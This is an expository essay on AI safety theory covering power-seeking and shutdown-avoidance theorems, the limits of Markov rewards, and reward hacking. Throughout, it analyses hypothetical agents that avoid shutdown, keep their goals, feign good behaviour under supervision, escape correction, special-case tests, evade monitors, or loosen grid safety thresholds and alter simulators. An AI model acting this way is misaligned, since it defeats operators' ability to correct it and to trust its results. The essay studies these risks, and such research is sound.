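Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is final, or stay on and then pick one of three other outcomes. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the utilities of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is best one time in four, so the agent stays on with probability 3/4. With n outcomes besides shutdown, the probability that it shuts down is 1/(n + 1).

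In the earlier switch example, reward stopped when the agent was off. Here the agent may well like being off, and it tends to stay on only because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from. If chance rather than the agent picked among the three outcomes, and the distribution of utilities were symmetric, the agent would be as likely to switch off as to stay on.

The tendency also weakens if staying on is costly. Let the utilities be uniform between 0 and 1, and subtract a cost c from whatever the agent gets by staying on. Then

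P(agent shuts down) = c + (1 − c⁴)/4

This is 1/4 when staying on carries no penalty and almost exactly 1/2 when c = 0.25. A penalty of a quarter of the utility range cancels the advantage of having three options instead of one.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

The one-in-four result also holds without independent draws. Any four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest utility in 6 of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) generalized this idea to Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states and asked which actions are optimal for most of the rearrangements.

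Each policy produces a pattern of visits to states, with later visits discounted. Suppose that action a leads to one set of patterns and action b to another, and that the agent can reach the states in each set only through that action. Suppose also that swapping certain states in pairs turns every pattern available after b into one available after a. Then, for any reward function and any discount, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states make a optimal as make b optimal. If a also offers some further pattern that could be uniquely best, then in at least some cases strictly more rearrangements make a optimal.

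The proof matches each rearrangement that favours b with its own partner that favours a. Whenever b is strictly better than a, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes a strictly better than b.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s) is the return from following the best policy from there. E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state, its current state has a power of 2/3.

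Few environments have such exact symmetries. A looser condition is enough for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because only the places where they could end up matter. Such agents tend not to settle in any one particular state when others are available, and since they can't leave shutdown, they tend to avoid it altogether. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of possible endings. Most ways of assigning rewards to screens therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even if those rewards are very different from the game's own score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the approach to agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing their goals can redirect their choices in the right way.

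The theorem is about how many rearrangements favour an action, which gives a probability only if all rearrangements are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others, since designers try to specify good rewards. They also say they have no formal account of when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others.

Thorstad objects that the count depends partly on how the modeller divides up the world. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep and can never leave. In the small example, if there were nine ways of counting sheep and still only three other outcomes, Dreamland would contain the best outcome in nine cases out of twelve. If we trust the count, we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we think an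 agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and it was already a poor guide when there was only one shutdown state. A defender could reply that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter, but that already assumes something about the agent's goals.

### When options can be ranked by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models decisions as finite trees, without rewards at each step. The agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and the agent can have any utility function over those outcomes. An agent has more power at a position in the tree when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries from there.

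"Larger" can mean several things. Tarsney considers a random agent, an expected utility maximizer whose utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function and gives total indifference zero probability. He proved what such an agent would do when it can move to either of two positions, X and Y:

| How X compares with Y | What a random agent does |
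|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | more likely than not to choose X |
| X's lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y would offer if some outcomes traded places, and others too | at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X's lotteries extend in every direction beyond those Y would offer if some outcomes traded places | more likely than not to choose X |

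These rankings don't depend on the agent's goal. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Survival ranks above death if a living agent could always get the same result as death by doing nothing. An all-purpose resource such as money might extend the set in every direction, though real resources only come close to this.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option ranks above the other. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, valuing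 one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's preferences. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents in general.

The prediction that a rational agent will seek power is much stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option can have higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

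Even so, the agent might not attempt to gain such power. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and carrying on as before is worth v. The agent makes the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than v. At v = 0.1, a chance of 11% is enough, but at v = 0.95 even a 90% chance is too low. So the prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if it could easily overpower everyone else than if it is one among many rivals. With many rivals, seeking power is risky and may rule out other things the agent wants.

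In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends ordering pizza would each go along with any suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents have incompatible aims and are unwilling to give way.

### What random desires favour

Gallow's results are more modest. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected desirability to the agent, that its desirability is distributed symmetrically around that value, and that how much the agent likes some worlds is no evidence of how much it likes others. In a one-off choice between two acts, each is then equally likely to be the better one. Random desires favour seizing resources over leaving them alone only if some further feature of the decision makes the odds uneven.

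If an agent has more than two acts to choose from and its desires are normally distributed, it is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it is less likely to be extreme. For example, the expected utility of a gamble over four equally likely worlds has half the standard deviation of the utility of a certain outcome, so the gamble is less likely to be the best or the worst option. It is unclear whether this favours seeking power. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer.

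Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, for much the same reason as in the counting argument. But this is different from a bias towards survival. An agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, the bias favours roulette, because it allows more choices later.

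The last bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose the first prize. The agent might care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: the first prize with its desires unchanged, the second prize with its desires unchanged, and the first prize with its desires changed. If the desirability of each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that the best one requires keeping its desires is two-thirds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

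Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's argument for survival, a living agent that does nothing can reach the same outcomes as a dead one. Gallow's worlds include what the agent did, so being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead, and the agent may care about the difference. Gallow's more detailed description seems more realistic for an agent that might care about its own conduct, but it removes the overlap that let Tarsney rank survival above death.

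### From random goals to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit an agent's training, because developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. They assume that the agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. For example, if the coin in a video game was always at the end of the level during training, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

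They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of the new states doesn't affect what was optimal in training, so it always produces another goal in the set. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take a goal that makes shutting down optimal, and a state that the agent could visit again and again if it carried on.
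2. Shutdown pays its reward only once. If shutting down is still optimal, its reward must be higher than that of the other state.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent could now collect the higher reward repeatedly by carrying on, so it avoids shutdown.

If there are n states of this kind, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it, and no two of these goals share a partner. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for n = 9. More states qualify if the agent is patient. A state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away with a discount factor of 0.9, or at most 459 steps away with a discount factor of 0.99.

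The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, because an agent that expected only negative rewards would prefer to stop. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set, which lets them treat the proportion of goals as a probability. They list this second assumption among the simplifications that future work should examine.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that this last assumption is implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. They will probably walk away, because they have learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong. If all goals compatible with past experience were equally likely, that experience would not guide behaviour in new situations. Current AI models also generalize in this way, and a model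 that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may well honour them in a new one.

Relaxing the assumption still leaves the theorem open to Thorstad's objection. If a goal that favours shutdown is at most k times as likely as each of its partners, the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n + k). For n = 9 and k = 10 that is 47%, and k would have to be about 900 to bring it down to 1%. If k stays fixed, even a very strong bias towards shutdown may be too weak to make shutdown likely once there are thousands of states. But a person who would help an old lady across the street doesn't become more likely to harm her as we think of more ways to do it. Similarly, if training teaches an agent to avoid a whole class of actions, k grows along with n.

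A better reply is based on which kinds of goal training can distinguish, rather than on counting states. An agent might want to do what its operators want, or it might want their approval. As long as the operators approve of exactly what they want, both goals lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs when the agent could guarantee approval by taking control of the people who give it. Experience with garden snakes doesn't help distinguish the goals, because both imply the same behaviour towards snakes. It is also hard to train an agent on the case where the goals differ without giving it a real opportunity to take control or convincing it that it has one. Thorstad accepts a related concern, that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

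Training might even favour dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. This good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another possible route. A reward function learned from comparisons can end up reflecting a state's value as a step towards something else, so that an agent treats the means as an end. In a three-state example, an agent that optimizes the learned reward gets an average true reward of −1 per step, although the best policy has a positive average. If power is a common means, an agent might come to seek it for its own sake in this way.

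Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of danger, but it doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near that high. Unless we assume that all goals are equally likely, we can't calculate the chance from the theorems and have to estimate it from evidence about which goals training instils.

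## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Turner and colleagues, like Krakovna and Kramar, represent an agent's goal as a reward function that gives each state a number. This leaves out goals that no such function can express, which may include some we would most like a powerful agent to have, such as "never lose the ability to be corrected".

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward, a single number received at each step. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues made a different claim, that reward is enough to produce intelligence, because all the abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent trained on a simple reward might become very intelligent even if many other goals can't be written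 as rewards, and every goal might have a matching reward even if no training process could use those rewards to produce a capable agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two claims and works out exactly when Sutton's is true.

### What counts as expressing a goal

Under a weak reading, the hypothesis is easy to prove for many goals. Suppose a designer wants the agent to follow a particular policy that picks a definite action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other is enough. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what training is meant to find out. The reward also penalizes a harmless mistake as much as a disastrous one.

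*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets a higher standard, that a reward should rank all policies correctly and not only identify the best one. Training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the designer will probably end up with an imperfect one, and the reward should favour less harmful policies over more harmful ones.

### The five axioms

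Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. These preferences also rank policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it leads to are always at least as good. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

They proved that a Markov reward can express such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t, such that for all lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between

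1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × B

and

1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × A

The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. A fair coin will decide which of two histories the agent gets, and one of the two has to be delayed by an extra step t. The agent must not care which one, even if it likes one history far more than the other. In terms of utility, the axiom comes to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

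In other words, adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference in their utility but can't reverse it. The utility of a history can then be calculated one step at a time, as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the history that follows it. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and γ(t) = 0 means that nothing after step t counts.

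It is easy to find a sensible goal that breaks this axiom. Suppose an agent works for two steps and should report a fault to its operator exactly once. Never reporting it is dangerous, and reporting it twice wastes the operator's time. What the agent observes is the same at both steps. The axiom then requires

u(report, report) − u(report, wait) = γ(report) × [u(report) − u(wait)]

u(wait, report) − u(wait, wait) = γ(wait) × [u(report) − u(wait)]

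The left side of the top line should be negative, because a second report is a nuisance. The left side of the bottom line should be positive, because the operator still doesn't know about the fault. Neither γ can be negative, so the expression in square brackets would have to be both negative and positive. So no Markov reward expresses this goal, although the goal satisfies the other four axioms.

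Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result by a different route. They begin with a weaker condition, memorylessness, which requires that the past never change how the agent ranks the futures open to it. They proved that preferences with this property need two numbers for each step, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h)

A car might pick up a second passenger at the start of a trip, after which every mile counts double, even though the state doesn't record how many passengers are on board. With this multiplier of 2, a three-mile trip is worth 6 instead of 3, and a ten-mile trip is worth 20 instead of 10. A plain sum of rewards could only add the same bonus to both trips. The multiplier is unnecessary only if the preferences also satisfy a stronger condition called additivity, which implies that each part of a trajectory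 can be improved without regard to the rest. Bowling and colleagues connected the two results by showing that, given their other four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. The car's preferences are therefore memoryless, but they fail the fifth axiom as Bowling and colleagues state it, because it doesn't allow a multiplier above 1.

### Two machines and two shifts

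In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found goals that no Markov reward can express. They suggest that one way to specify a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In their example, there are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. No Markov reward can express this task.

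To make this concrete, suppose a factory robot works a day shift and a night shift in turn, and runs machine A or machine B in each. Each machine should run once every 24 hours, and it doesn't matter which one runs by day. Let dA and dB be the rewards for running A and B by day, let nA and nB be the rewards for running them by night, and let γ be the discount per shift. Starting from a day shift, the four possible policies have these values:

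| Policy | Acceptable? | Value × (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|---|
| A by day, B by night | yes | dA + γnB |
| B by day, A by night | yes | dB + γnA |
| A in both shifts | no | dA + γnA |
| B in both shifts | no | dB + γnB |

Whatever the rewards are, the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones. So no reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, and if the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well. The designer can reward running A by day and running B by night separately, but cares about the combination. For the same reason, no reward can express the goal "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid that may choose any direction.

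To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each configuration. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the two-state example is not an isolated case, but people don't choose their goals at random, so we can infer little from it about how many of the goals people actually have are affected.

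They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Several aims

A single reward can express several aims if the designer would trade them off at fixed rates. For example, the reward for a self-driving taxi could be a weighted sum of safety, punctuality and energy use. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that if the weights vary with circumstances, the designer can include those circumstances in the state.

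Skalse and Abate proved that if a Markov reward ranks policies the same way as some combination of several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximizing whichever aim is doing worst, giving one aim strict priority over another, or pursuing one aim subject to a minimum level of another.

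A designer might want safety to take strict priority over everything else. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This violates continuity, because no mixture of a very good safe outcome and the terrible one is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome. A large penalty doesn't have the same effect, because an agent facing a penalty of a million will still accept a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster for any gain above 0.001. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that such strict preferences need a reward with two components. The agent compares policies by their probability of safety and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

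When rewards rank one aim strictly above another, the mathematics stays manageable, since some policy that depends only on the current state and never acts at random is best from every starting point. One proposal is to use such rewards to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. But strict priority suits only aims that can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice. This is a serious limitation in an open-ended world. The lower aim counts only when actions tie on the higher one, and almost everything an agent does has some tiny effect on the probability of a disaster, so ties would hardly ever occur and the agent would neglect its work. An agent that gave absolute priority to preventing accidents would also disable its off switch if that made an accident a billionth less likely.

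A limit on risk is more practical, but it violates the independence axiom, as Barrington's revolver example showed. Bowling and colleagues show that maximizing one reward while requiring a minimum level of another can also violate the continuity axiom.

Some aims may be impossible to weigh against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. No reward function can represent this incomparability, so a designer who wants an agent to have such preferences has to specify them another way.

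### Attitudes to risk

An agent that maximizes expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5. Economists usually represent a more cautious agent with a utility function that flattens out as total reward grows. One example is the square root of total undiscounted reward. For an agent that has earned nothing so far, the certain 5 has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√11 ≈ 1.66, so it takes the certain 5. If it has already earned 100, the certain 5 gives √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble gives ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27, so it gambles.

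These preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they fail temporal indifference, because the past reverses the ranking of two futures. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can produce this kind of caution in general. If two reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns differ only in scale and zero point. A designer therefore can't adjust the rewards so that the new return is the square root or logarithm of the old one. There are exceptions in special environments that the designer knows in detail, such as a tree-shaped one where the current state reveals the whole history.

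Other attitudes to risk conflict with independence. In the Allais paradox, many people change their preference between two gambles when a prize that is equally likely in both is replaced by the same alternative in each. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a limit on the goals that rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues respond to the wider evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This response works for the Allais paradox if the people in the experiments made a mistake, but not if they care about certainty for its own sake, because certainty is then part of their goal.

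### Keeping correction possible

Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back. They call such tasks modal, the philosophical term for claims about possibility or necessity. A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what the agent could reach. They prove that in any one known environment, every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward. But no single ordinary reward is equivalent in all environments, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no real difference.

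"Never lose the ability to be corrected" is a task of this kind. Suppose an agent works in two buildings with the same layout, and its operator can turn it off by radio. The signal reaches every room except the old building's basement, so the agent should stay out of that basement but may enter the new one. If the state records only which room the agent is in, any reward must treat the two basements alike. A penalty for entering would keep the agent out of a safe room in the new building, but without the penalty, nothing in the reward stops it from going out of reach in the old one.

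Rewarding the agent for stopping whenever someone presses the switch doesn't solve this, because nobody might press it while the agent is in the basement. The agent's history would then be the same in both buildings, although it could have been stopped in only one. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are preferences over histories, so their theorem doesn't cover this goal, regardless of its axioms.

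The designer could write a suitable reward for each building by listing the rooms without a signal. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people set tasks in environments they don't fully understand. The objection is especially strong for a superintelligent agent, because its operators might have to list all the ways it could escape correction, including ones they would never have thought of. Specialized algorithms exist for some modal tasks, and Skalse and Abate sketch a more general approach, so the result limits what ordinary rewards can express but not necessarily what an agent can learn.

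### What a longer memory costs

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that most of these examples use an artificially poor description of the state. Bowling and colleagues show how much this reply achieves. If the reward may depend on the whole history so far, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. Let the reward for step t after history h be

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

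When we add up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history. In the fault-reporting example, the agent gets 1 for its first report and loses 1 for a second. The factory robot needs to remember which machine ran last, and the cautious gambler needs a running total of its earnings.

But memory doesn't help with goals that break the other four axioms, so strict priorities, limits on risk and gaps in preferences still can't be written as a reward. Memory helps with correction only if the state includes whether the operator could still stop the agent. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on things the designer observes and the agent doesn't, so an engineer could measure the radio signal in each room. Somebody would still have to find out what correction depends on and keep checking it.

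The reply also makes the hypothesis nearly empty, because a utility function over complete histories can make almost any behaviour optimal, including that of the robot in the earlier example that only twitches. Knowing that every goal has a reward in this sense gives a designer very little help in finding one.

The number of histories also grows quickly with their length. With ten possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the full history directly as computationally intractable and trains agents to compress it instead. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest memory that a given set of preferences requires. His method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent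 between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after every possible next step. The resulting memory can be much smaller than the full history, but it grows with the length of the task unless there is some restriction on how preferences depend on the past. Someone also has to specify the preferences before the method can determine what to remember.

A popular compromise is the reward machine, a small automaton that moves between a few internal states as the task progresses and gives rewards accordingly. For the fault-reporting agent, it would have one state for "not yet reported" and another for "reported". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that the usual kind relies on a labelling function, which turns raw observations into events such as "the agent has reported the fault", and proposes a version that doesn't need one. *RM-VLM* (2026)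 has a language model write the machine and its list of events from a description of the task in ordinary English. This saves the designer a lot of work, but if the model misreads the description, the agent will be trained on the wrong goal.

Language models that work as agents are a partial exception to this, because their input often contains the whole transcript. Their state is therefore already close to the full history, and a grader can score a finished transcript as a whole. But almost every long transcript is new, so the grader has to score cases unlike any that people have checked.

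Designers can also specify goals without using a single sum of rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to sentences and preferences to their meanings. It lists several languages that can express goals Markov rewards can't, including temporal logic, which has terms such as "always" and "until". Markov rewards remain attractive because standard algorithms can optimize them efficiently. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds none that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize. For example, reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't.

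Whether a reward can express a goal matters even when nobody writes the reward by hand. Many methods for learning a reward from human judgments assume that a Markov reward can express what people want. If none can, these methods will still produce one, and the output may not show that part of the goal is missing.

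## What an agent trained by reward comes to want

A designer may write down the wrong reward, even if some other reward would express the goal perfectly. An agent trained on the right reward may still end up wanting something else. It may pursue the reward signal itself, or something that merely coincided with reward in training. People often call all three problems "reward hacking", although they have different causes and need different remedies.

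A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests could fail in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example | Would better tests prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward misstates the aim | The tests miss some bugs, and the agent leaves those bugs in | Yes |
| The agent pursues the reward signal | The agent writes good code while that is the easiest way to score, and edits the scores once it can | Not reliably |
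| The agent pursues something that went with reward | Every good solution in training was short, and the agent shortens programs that need to be long | Only if some training problems need long solutions |

Reward hacking is the behaviour of getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Reward-seeking is a motive, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as good behaviour earns the most reward.

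### When the reward misstates the aim

Most rewards are proxies. Passing tests stands in for working code, and a user's approval stands in for a helpful answer. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

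The coding agent shows how a proxy can work well at first and fail later. Suppose it has ten bugs to fix, each with its own test, and its reward is the number of tests passed. An honest attempt fixes the bug and passes the test 70% of the time. The agent could also special-case the test, writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. This always passes and fixes nothing. The developers value a fixed bug at 1, an open bug at 0 and a disguised bug at −1, because they will ship it in the belief that it is gone. If the agent special-cases a share x of the tests, then on average

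reward = 10 × [0.7 × (1 − x) + x] = 7 + 3x

true value = 10 × [0.7 × (1 − x) − x] = 7 − 17x

The reward and the true value are both 7 when the agent never special-cases, but when it does nothing else, the reward is 10 and the true value is −10. An agent that hasn't discovered special-casing can raise its reward only by getting better at fixing bugs, so the reward looks like a good proxy until the agent becomes clever enough to exploit it.

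The obvious repair is to add a penalty for special-casing tests, but this can train the agent to evade the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches half of the special-cased tests, and each detection subtracts 2 from the agent's reward. Special-casing then earns 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 on average, and honest work earns 0.7. But a subtler version that the monitor catches only 5% of the time earns 0.9, so training will favour it if the agent finds it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite several cases of models learning to get past their monitors in this way in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead confine what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can remove even hacks that the monitor missed, though they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

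### How good a proxy has to be

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if an agent could raise the expected proxy return and lower the expected true return by switching from one policy to another. EA Crux Project's *Reward Hacking* summarizes their result as "imperfect proxies are almost always hackable when policies vary continuously". More exactly, when the available policies include some policy and every small adjustment of its action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same expected return.

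Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Two such sums rise and fall together under every small change in those frequencies only if their weights match, up to a positive scale factor and differences that add the same amount to the return under every policy. If the weights differ in any other way, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other.

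A proxy can rank the individual options correctly and still fail this test. Suppose the true values per bug are 0.7 for an honest attempt, 0 for leaving the bug alone and −1 for special-casing, while the proxy values are 0.7, 0 and −0.5. The order is the same, but switching from leaving every bug alone to special-casing half of them and honestly attempting the rest raises the average proxy value per bug from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the true value from 0 to −0.15.

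The best policy under this proxy is still to work honestly, so an agent that optimized the proxy perfectly would do no harm. The theorem shows that a harmful exchange exists, but not that training will lead an agent to make it. The theorem also fails for finite sets of policies. For example, if the agent had to treat all bugs the same way, a proxy that scored idleness and special-casing equally would be imperfect but unhackable.

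### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a stronger conclusion about very capable agents. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but there may be too many others to list.

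In the formal model, the designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, where an outcome is a whole course of future events. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. A robot whose neural network has random settings will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that competently maximizes a random reward would rearrange the world to suit it, which would probably be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T set somewhere between these two levels. They prove that an agent can avoid catastrophe only if

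I ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ ε)

Here I is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward, and ε is the expected true value of maximizing the best reward chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability T to one that lands heads with probability ε, and it grows as safe outcomes become harder to find. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these chances. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be within reach, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe ones before the agent can expect to find one it can attain.

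With T = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, but a large company could supply it. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with perhaps terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. The theorem is therefore more or less discouraging depending on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to reach any particular one.

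It also has two demanding conditions. The true reward must be statistically independent of what the agent is able to bring about, and the rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, so the agent can learn nothing about similar outcomes from finding that one is good. A further theorem relaxes the second condition by letting rewards be equal within known groups of outcomes and independent between groups, with p now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are about equally attainable in a deterministic environment. This seems doubtful for broad groups. If a designer valued all outcomes in which the agent leaves the world roughly as it was, and the agent could nearly always reach one of them, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The designer would still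 have to tell the agent exactly which outcomes belong to that group, which would then be the difficult part.

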